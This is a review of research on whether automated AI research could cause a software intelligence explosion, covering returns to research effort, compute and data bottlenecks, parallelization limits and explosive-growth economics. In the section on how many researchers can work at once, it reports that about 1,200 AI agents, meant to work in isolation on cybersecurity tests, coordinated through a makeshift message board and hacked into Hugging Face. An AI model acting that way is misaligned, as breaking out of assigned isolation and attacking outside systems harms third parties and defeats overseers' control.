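In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated values of r between 1 and 4 by comparing how often software efficiency had doubled in various areas of AI with how fast research inputs had grown.

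Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r separately for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. They used the number of papers published in each field as a proxy for research effort, and measured progress by how quickly new algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a model to a given performance. The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty was large, and the whole 90% interval was above 1 only for language models.

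They also measured effort a different way, using OpenAI's records from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. These figures give an r of about 1.3 if only staff count as research input, and just under 1 if computing also counts, with the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give it.

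*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar ratio but measures efficiency mainly by the computing needed to run a model rather than train it. This is a better measure because the computing needed to run a model determines how many automated researchers a company can run. The paper puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year, staff growth at 2.4-fold, and r at 1.07.

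The table also includes an estimate by Erdil and colleagues (2024) for computer chess, where decades of playing-strength ratings make progress easier to measure. Its central value is the only one below 1. The ranges come from different methods and are not strictly comparable.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
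| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | – | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | – | 1–4 |

Together, the estimates make an r above 1 plausible but don't establish it. They are also less independent than they appear in a table, because several rely on the same few measurements of software progress.

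### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues use the estimates to work out how fast an explosion might be. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three subfields gives l = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation starts when AI has taken over all the research and software is still improving at today's pace, which they put at one doubling every 4.5 months.

The difference l − b is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. A tenfold growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times:

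4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's worth of software progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Nine doublings take 17 months, but infinitely many take only 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The model's pace of progress therefore becomes infinite two months after the model reaches the result that Chan and colleagues report. If T is those 19 months, the pace after t months is 1/(1 − t/T) times today's, which gives the following schedule.

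| Pace compared with today | Months after full automation | Software compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9.5 | 6 times as good |
| 5 times | 15.2 | 62 times |
| 10 times | 17.1 | 370 times |
| 100 times | 18.8 | 130,000 times |
| infinite | 19.0 | infinite |

The upper rows are more trustworthy than the lower ones. A doubled pace requires the equation to hold for two and a half more doublings of software, a fairly short extrapolation. A tenfold pace requires l and b to stay the same while software becomes several hundred times better, and researchers would have to complete the ninth doubling in only about two weeks. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

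The value of l is also suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated work and made each other more productive. That conflicts with the usual assumption that l is at most 1. The most likely explanation is poor data. For each subfield, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress instead of a year-by-year record. An average gives little information about the two exponents separately, though their ratio may be more reliable.

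Lowering l while keeping r at 1.39 slows the acceleration. With l = 1, the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months instead of 17. With l = 0.5, it takes 44 months and requires software to become about 15 million times as good, which may not be possible. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and l − b determines how fast.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much, since every later time is proportional to it. Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI uses a threefold improvement each year, which means a doubling every 7.6 months. With the original l and b, progress would then reach the tenfold pace after 29 months. If software has instead been doubling every 4.5 months, the same growth in staff has produced more progress than Ho and Whitfill assumed, and r is probably higher than they estimated.

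The five-week figure also calls for caution because the calculation speeds up only software and holds the number of chips fixed, while part of today's AI progress comes from adding chips. Tadepalli cites an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. If that share applied to AI progress in general, software improving ten times as fast would mean AI progress at 4.6 times today's pace, and a year's worth would take about eleven weeks.

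### The jump at the start

All of these timetables begin at today's pace, although automation would probably add a great many researchers from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, a day. In tests on research tasks, AI models used about 500,000 tokens in the length of a human workday. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

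If a company with 2,000 human researchers gained 20 million artificial ones overnight, its workforce would grow 10,000-fold. Even with l = 1, the equation would shorten the first doubling from 4.5 months to about 20 minutes, a forecast nobody defends. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Jones designed the equation for economies where inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and it doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel.

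The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version with such a limit. In his equation, the benefit of extra researchers depends on how good the software already is, so suddenly adding many of them cannot produce a sudden leap. But this version is harder to fit to data.

Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the jump as a separate unknown. Their simulations combine it with the distance to the limits of software and with r, which has a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Assuming full automation, they estimate a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one, and about 20% that more than ten years would. These probabilities depend heavily on judgement, especially about the limits of software, which nobody knows how to measure. Still, they describe the possible outcomes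 better than asking only whether r exceeds 1.

Two hypothetical cases show why. Suppose first that l is 0.8 and b is 1, so that r is 0.8 and there is no explosion, but that automation makes research eight times as fast on the first day. The pace then declines steadily, but software still doubles about ten times in the first year, which would have taken almost four years at the old rate. In the second case, r is 1.07, l is 1 and there is no initial jump. Growth accelerates and eventually becomes infinite, but it takes more than seven years to become ten times as fast as at the start, and by then software must have improved by a factor of about 10¹⁵. People would notice the first case much sooner, although only the second is an explosion in the mathematical sense.

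### What might be wrong with r

Most of the data come from years when AI companies were also buying computing power very rapidly, so some of the gains that researchers credit to better algorithms may have required the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves performance greatly in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find fewer such improvements, which would make the true r lower than the historical one.

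Other errors have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training on particular skills and better tools, which have contributed much of the recent progress. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas borrowed from another. For example, language models use "residual connections", which let signals skip layers of a network and came largely from research on computer vision. The estimate based on OpenAI's inputs leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that staff and computing have grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including universities would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r.

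The more basic difficulty is that most of the estimates measure A as training efficiency. If A were the efficiency with which a model runs, the step from A to E would be simple, because twice the efficiency means twice as many copies. But more efficient training lets a company build a more capable model with the same chips, rather than run more copies. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the workforce, which they call potentially questionable.

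Ord objects that an equation about efficiency describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, since the number of AI researchers grows but each is no smarter than before. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that helped more.

Tadepalli instead criticises the equation for treating a weak researcher as a fraction of a strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. To avoid this, Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a unit of computing does on them.

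A software intelligence explosion requires AI systems both to become more efficient and to take on new tasks. If they become more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to humans hold back research as a whole. If they take on new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work, and the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort, and both returns must be above 1 for an explosion to occur.

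The returns for efficiency are 1.07, as shown in the table. To estimate the returns for capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR found that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. After deducting the part due to growing computing power, Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

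Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs merely cover the range of published estimates. The rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ tenfold, accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

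Efficiency was lower than capability in 80% of the simulations, but it is less certain to be the weaker of the two than this result suggests. The capability figure depends on the assumptions that a task's length determines whether AI can do it and that the 96 test tasks are typical of AI research. If some short tasks require judgement that AI models lack, capability could be the tighter limit.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

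Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* challenges the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, rather than any particular estimate of r. He considers this claim extraordinary because it requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and he thinks its defenders haven't provided the unusually strong evidence it needs.

He also gives reasons to expect that growth would slow. Good ideas become harder to find, a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part, and machines need energy and materials. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than the resources that produce it. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, yet performance in chess, Go and weather forecasting has improved only roughly linearly. If each equal step in intelligence takes twice the computing power of the one before,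 doubling a machine's computing power raises its intelligence by only one step.

The philosophical arguments that Thorstad examines are vulnerable to these points. Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. He suggested that a modest difference in ability had made an enormous difference in the result. But one comparison can't show that the gains would continue through many generations of machines, each facing harder problems than the last.

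Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* models a system's rate of improvement as the "optimization power" that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. This is close to Jones's equation with l = 1, where recalcitrance is A^(b−1). Bostrom gave examples of how recalcitrance might be low, such as a single missing insight that would suddenly make existing hardware far more useful, but Thorstad finds them too speculative. The more recent work tries to measure recalcitrance, which Bostrom only discussed.

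The economic models already account for the objection that ideas get harder to find, since every model in this section assumes that b is greater than zero. An explosion fails to occur only if b is greater than l, and the history of chips shows that a field can have severe diminishing returns without meeting that condition. Drug research, one of Thorstad's examples, has done much worse than chips. The disagreement is therefore about which of the two fields AI research resembles, and no general principle can settle that.

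His point about intelligence growing slowly is harder to answer. It concerns the assumption that E is proportional to A. If the effective workforce grows only as A^c, with c below 1, the same substitution gives an exponent of 1 + cl − b, so progress accelerates only if c × r is greater than 1. With r at 1.39, c has to be above 0.72. If each doubling of A adds only a fixed amount to the workforce, progress eventually slows for any b above zero.

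Defenders can reply that running more copies doesn't require growth in intelligence, so c is 1 for improvements in efficiency. But this supports only Ord's labour explosion, a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. They can also question his measurements, because the steady gains in chess depend on the logarithmic Elo scale, and nobody knows which scale corresponds to usefulness in research. Ho and Whitfill suggest that a small gain in intelligence might be worth many extra researchers, which would raise r, or that intelligence might have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. They propose experiments to measure what drives software progress, because historical data can't separate the possible causes.

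Thorstad's demand for strong evidence also has less force against weaker claims. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, which requires neither endless acceleration nor minds far beyond the human range. A temporary speed-up of that size is a smaller departure from experience, given that software efficiency already doubles several times in two years. Still, estimates of r that extend well below 1 would not satisfy someone who asks for proof that an explosion will happen. Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary but argue that governments should prepare because the stakes are so high, a conclusion that doesn't require an explosion to be likely.

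## What could hold the research loop back: compute, data, hard tasks and time

The timetables for a software intelligence explosion come from an equation whose only input is research labour. AI companies also need chips for experiments, data to train on, and time for training runs to finish. If one of these stays scarce while AI researchers multiply, it can become a bottleneck, meaning an input or task that limits total output however abundant everything else is.

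### Why the slowest part sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on work that AI can speed up and 10 on work that it can't. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does its part in no time at all, the project still takes 10 days, so the total gain can never exceed tenfold. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research:

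maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI accelerates, and S is how many times faster that share gets done. As S increases, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). Duraisamy admits that this is simplistic.

The law assumes that every project needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, but people can often make do with less of whatever is scarce. A company short of chips can think harder about which experiments are worth running. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2. If companies keep the same ratio whatever the price, σ is 0. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes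 when it is above 1.

The usual formula for combining chips K and research labour L into total research effort F is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on chips. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table sets γ to one half, holds the chips fixed and shows how much total research effort rises as labour increases.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
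|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 11 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times | no limit |

When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can raise output only up to a ceiling, though that ceiling may be high. With σ at 0.5, output can at most double if chips have a weight of 0.5, but it can grow up to tenfold if their weight is 0.1. Showing that two inputs are complements therefore rules out endless acceleration but not a large one-off gain.

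### Does AI research run out of chips?

A software intelligence explosion would, by definition, happen on a fixed stock of chips, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this constraint among the strongest objections to the idea.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI companies. They put the formula above into the growth equation in place of research labour, so that the growth rate of software becomes F^l / A^b. Once AI does all the research, there are three cases:

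- If σ is above 1, chips don't matter in the long run, and an explosion requires the returns to research effort, r, to be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. With a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates.
- If σ is below 1, research effort levels off and progress slows, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

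The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so the companies' response should show how easily one can replace the other.

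Whether computing power can substitute for researchers depends on what the model counts as an input. The first version counts computing power. Companies greatly increased their computing per employee as the price of computing fell, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so in this version chips and researchers are good substitutes.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. The largest runs grew so much that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as buyers do with something they can't replace. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without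 extra experiments.

Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second calculation, which probably explains much of its close fit. The first calculation has a different problem, because compute per employee would have risen even if chips could not replace any researchers. Companies bought more compute largely because bigger models worked better.

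*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later, very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

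The disagreement is mainly about whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. Historical evidence suggests that they often can't. Tadepalli describes a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the model contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else a factor of about 2.6. A company that tested ideas only on small models could have missed most of this progress.

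However, researchers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs that predict the performance of larger ones. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve this extrapolation. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if an experiment a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many, but this fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To get around the limit, AI researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, and no one has yet measured whether they can.

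They could also look for improvements that need little testing. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Halving the training time would take about 69 improvements of that size.

### Tasks that only people can do

This assumes AI can do every part of the research, but in the nearer future people will still have to do some of it. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

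Tadepalli's model, in which AI has to become more efficient and also take on new tasks, has the same ingredients. The tasks are complements, with σ at 0.61. When AI takes over a share α of them, the human researchers, whose total number is L, move to the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output then can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do alone.

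| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 134,000 times |

The middle column follows Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of 0.61 the ceiling is far higher, because plentiful automated work can partly make up for scarce human work. Nobody has measured this elasticity for AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of automation across the whole economy and considers values from 0 to 0.83.

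Because of this ceiling, efficiency alone is not enough for an explosion. Automating new tasks alone is not enough either, because output can never exceed that of the human researchers plus the human equivalent of the AI researchers. In the model, people always keep some tasks, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimates the returns to research effort at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both have to be above 1, and they were in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency fell short in another 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

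The figure of 3.45 is somewhat high, since the median across the simulations was 2.01. It depends heavily on σ, and the baseline value of 0.61 is towards the upper end of Tadepalli's range. With σ at 0 and the other baseline values unchanged, the capability returns would be about 1.35, only modestly above 1.

The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, for which Tadepalli combines four estimates. The highest, a 3.2-fold improvement each year, comes from the falling price of running openly available models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only the gains in Gundlach's study that did not depend on scale. Part of this uncertainty is therefore the same as the uncertainty about small experiments.

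Tadepalli measures the growth of research staff mainly since late 2022, but the fall in running costs only between April 2024 and November 2025. If staff grew at a different rate during that shorter period, the estimated efficiency returns of 1.07 would change, and a small drop could put them below 1.

The model leaves out most of what Whitfill and Wu studied. The only compute it includes is for running AI researchers. It sets no limit on compute for experiments or for training new models, so the 49% doesn't account for either bottleneck. This makes the model too favourable to an explosion. But it also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as merely a more efficient worker. This could make an explosion look less likely than it is, since some forecasters expect such judgement to drive one. The model also can't describe what happens once people have no research tasks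 left.

Hard tasks would stop holding back the research loop if they were automated too. Many people expect research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, to be among the last skills automated. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes already predict better than human experts which ideas will work. But GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks will stay hard for long. Anthropic has sorted its own research and development work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has taken over each. These ratings are close to the data required for Tadepalli's model, but Anthropic has published only the totals.

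Uneven automation could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts", accelerations that begin and then stall. An observer could mistake the first few months of a spurt for an explosion. Suppose a model relies on two processes that each use half its compute. If AI researchers cut the compute for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles, and the process they can't improve then uses nearly all the remaining compute. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's capacity, it can't get more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in reducing the cost of running a model, and less in designing new kinds of network.

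### Training runs and retraining

Some research takes time no matter who does it. Chan and colleagues consider the most significant example to be training runs, which can take three months or more.

In their own timetable, software doubles nine times in 17 months, and the last doubling takes about two weeks. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, all nine would take about 29 months, and progress would never exceed 1.5 times today's pace.

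A minimum length for each round rules out a singularity, but a round can still bring more than one doubling. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law based on the idea that people with more capacity can take on larger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. A company with millions of AI researchers could prepare many more improvements for each training run. To reach ten times today's pace with three-month runs, each run would have to deliver nearly seven doublings, which means software about a hundred times as good. That seems a lot to attempt in one step, because researchers discover some improvements only after seeing the results of earlier ones.

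Companies may not have to retrain from scratch, though. They can keep improving an existing model through post-training, such as practice on particular skills. Chan and colleagues say this might avoid long training runs, but that it is unclear how much post-training can improve a model.

More efficient training would also shorten the runs. After nine doublings of training efficiency, a company could repeat today's three-month run in about four hours on the same chips. The resulting model would be no more capable than today's, so the company would have to trade speed against capability. It could split the gain evenly, for example, with four-day runs that each accomplish as much as 23 of today's. On these figures, training time looks less fixed than the other limits, at least until efficiency stops improving.

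### How many researchers can work at once?

Even without long training runs, the pace of research would depend on how well a large workforce could divide up its work. In the standard growth equation it always can, so enough researchers could double the quality of software in minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a robot factory to show why this is implausible. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator, though, would let them test many changes at once.

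Trammell calls tools like the simulator "parallelization technology". In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for using them all at once. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, so historical data show little about how a shortage of the technology would limit progress. Automation could suddenly make the technology the scarcer of the two.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the explosion occurs as before. If it improves somewhat more slowly, the explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

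In a rough version of the model, the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^q, where q is below 1 but nobody has estimated its value. Progress then accelerates only if q × r is above 1, the same condition as for a workforce that grows more slowly than software quality.

The limit exists partly because some steps in an experiment depend on earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making also have steps that depend on earlier ones, so computers can't solve them efficiently by doing many calculations in parallel.

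The other reason is coordination. *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes Brooks's law as the rule that communication overhead grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and the 20 million AI researchers that OpenAI might be able to run would form about 200 trillion pairs.

Trammell points out that new copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. He expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together when machines replace people. But identical copies also have the same blind spots. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied eventually.

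There is little evidence so far. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared a single automated laboratory with three that worked in parallel and shared their papers. The single laboratory wrote 40 papers and reached 78.2% accuracy, while the three wrote 120 and reached 79.8%. The three got to each level of accuracy sooner but sometimes duplicated each other's experiments. Tripling the work added only 1.6 percentage points, though accuracy may also get harder to raise as it increases, and a test with three laboratories is weak evidence of how millions of researchers would perform.

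AI agents have also coordinated in much larger numbers. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests, organised themselves through a makeshift message board and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. This suggests that a thousand agents can cooperate with little human help, but it doesn't show that they could avoid duplicating each other's research.

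Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The fixed period helps separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas running out. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit on useful group size can rise.

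### Answers that take a long time to check

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress after 2028. People can write new examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have.

Researchers disagree about how serious a shortage of high-quality data would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers predicting that it will hold AI back. They also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most improvements in algorithms have had the same effect as adding data. If that continues, better algorithms would make up for the shortage.

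Models can also produce their own training material. They attempt a problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and the models learn from the attempts that succeed. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this method. It also suits parts of AI research, since an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster. But an agent that proposes a new kind of network may have to wait for a large training run to find out whether it works, so a shortage of chips can slow feedback on such ideas.

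Fields such as biology may have to rely on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve its own algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Because the feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, AI research could accelerate while the broad ones improve at a steady or falling rate, if each doubling of software efficiency adds less to them than the one before. They think progress on easily checked tasks might eventually spill over to other tasks. Until then, biologists would have far better software and mathematical tools but would wait just as long for cells to grow.

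## From faster AI to explosive economic growth

Better AI does not automatically make the rest of the economy grow faster, since a builder with an excellent AI assistant still has to lay bricks. Economists have therefore asked what would happen if machines replaced people in most kinds of work, not just in AI research. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls growth explosive when world output (the value of everything the world produces in a year) rises by more than 30% a year. At that rate output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

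### An economy that builds its own workers

In the simplest standard model, output Y depends on technology A, the stock of machines K and labour L:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K covers everything people build to produce other things, including factories and software. The weight on machines, α, is roughly a third to two fifths in rich countries. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. But if α is a third, doubling the machines alone raises output by only 26%, because there are too few people to work with them.

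Suppose the workforce stays constant, technology improves by g% a year, and people invest a fixed share of output in new machines. Output growth then settles at g/(1−α). If g is 1%, output grows 1.5% a year when α is a third, 3% when it is two thirds, and 10% when it is 0.9. Partial automation raises α and speeds up growth, but only to a higher constant rate.

If machines can do all the work, α is 1 and labour drops out:

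Y = AK

The stock of machines now grows at a rate of sA − δ, where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. If a machine costs $100,000 and does $50,000 worth of work a year, A is 0.5. If people also invest a quarter of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the stock of machines and output both grow by 7.5% a year. This rate is high, but it stays constant as long as A does.

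If A also improves by 2% a year, output grows by 9.5% a year at first, 22% a year after 35 years and 47% a year after 70. Growth keeps accelerating because each machine produces more, which pays for more machines. This is the doubly exponential growth of the earlier examples, so output is still finite at every date.

A finite-time singularity requires machines to do research as well. More output then pays for more machine researchers, technology improves faster, and output rises again. The loop driven by population growth worked the same way until people began to have fewer children.

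### Singularities with some human work left

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of singularity. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date, as in the example with A improving by 2% a year. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

They find that Type II doesn't require machines to do everything. Let machines contribute to research with a weight of β, and let b measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, as before. With a constant number of human researchers,

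dA/dt = K^β × A^(1−b)

Output becomes infinite in finite time if

β / ((1−α) × b) > 1

A 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to 1/(1−α)% more machines, because higher output pays for more investment. Those machines raise research effort by β/(1−α)%. The original improvement also makes the next one b% harder, so growth accelerates if β/(1−α) is greater than b.

For the economy as a whole, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that b is about 3. Even if machines did all the research, so that β was 1, the left-hand side would be only 0.5 with α at a third, so automating research alone would not be enough for a singularity. The left-hand side would pass 1 once α exceeded two thirds, so an economy could reach a singularity while people still did almost a third of the work outside research. If machines did all the work outside research, any contribution they made to research would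 eventually produce a singularity, however large b was.

The exponents in these equations are based on the assumption that the economy can fairly easily substitute one kind of work for another. Aghion and his co-authors think this is too generous, and their main model treats tasks as complements. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on the tasks that remain expensive, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. The usual example is American farming, which employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today. Food became so cheap that further gains in farming now add little to total output.

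In this version, automation can continue forever without accelerating growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth can settle at a constant rate, with workers keeping a constant share of income. Economies have been automating work since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth in the richest countries has been fairly steady for about 150 years, which fits the model well. We can't infer from this record what would happen if machines took over the last human tasks, because that has never happened.

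### Nordhaus's seven tests

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can, but that this would not make productivity rise much faster. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus found these two predictions hard to reconcile. Simon had wrongly assumed that the share of income going to the owners of capital would stay roughly constant. Nordhaus built a model in which this share can rise, and worked out what official statistics should look like if a singularity were approaching.

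In his model, "information capital" (computers, software and the like) improves at a constant rate, with no research loop. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and everything else. If it is below 1, progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy, because computing can't replace goods such as food. If it is above 1, producers keep switching to the input that improves fastest, until information capital produces more information capital with almost no labour.

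In his example, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise, because output grows faster than the workers' share of it shrinks, and by year 80 they are growing at 200% a year.

Nordhaus ran one test on what consumers buy and six on how the economy produces it, all on American data.

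| What he measured | What a nearby singularity would look like | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | shifts towards the goods whose prices fall fastest | a slight shift the other way |
| Productivity growth | speeds up | a slight decline since 1949 |
| Capital's share of income | rises towards 100% | up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Price of capital goods compared with wages | falls faster and faster | down 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% |
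| Capital per unit of output | rises very fast | slowly falling |
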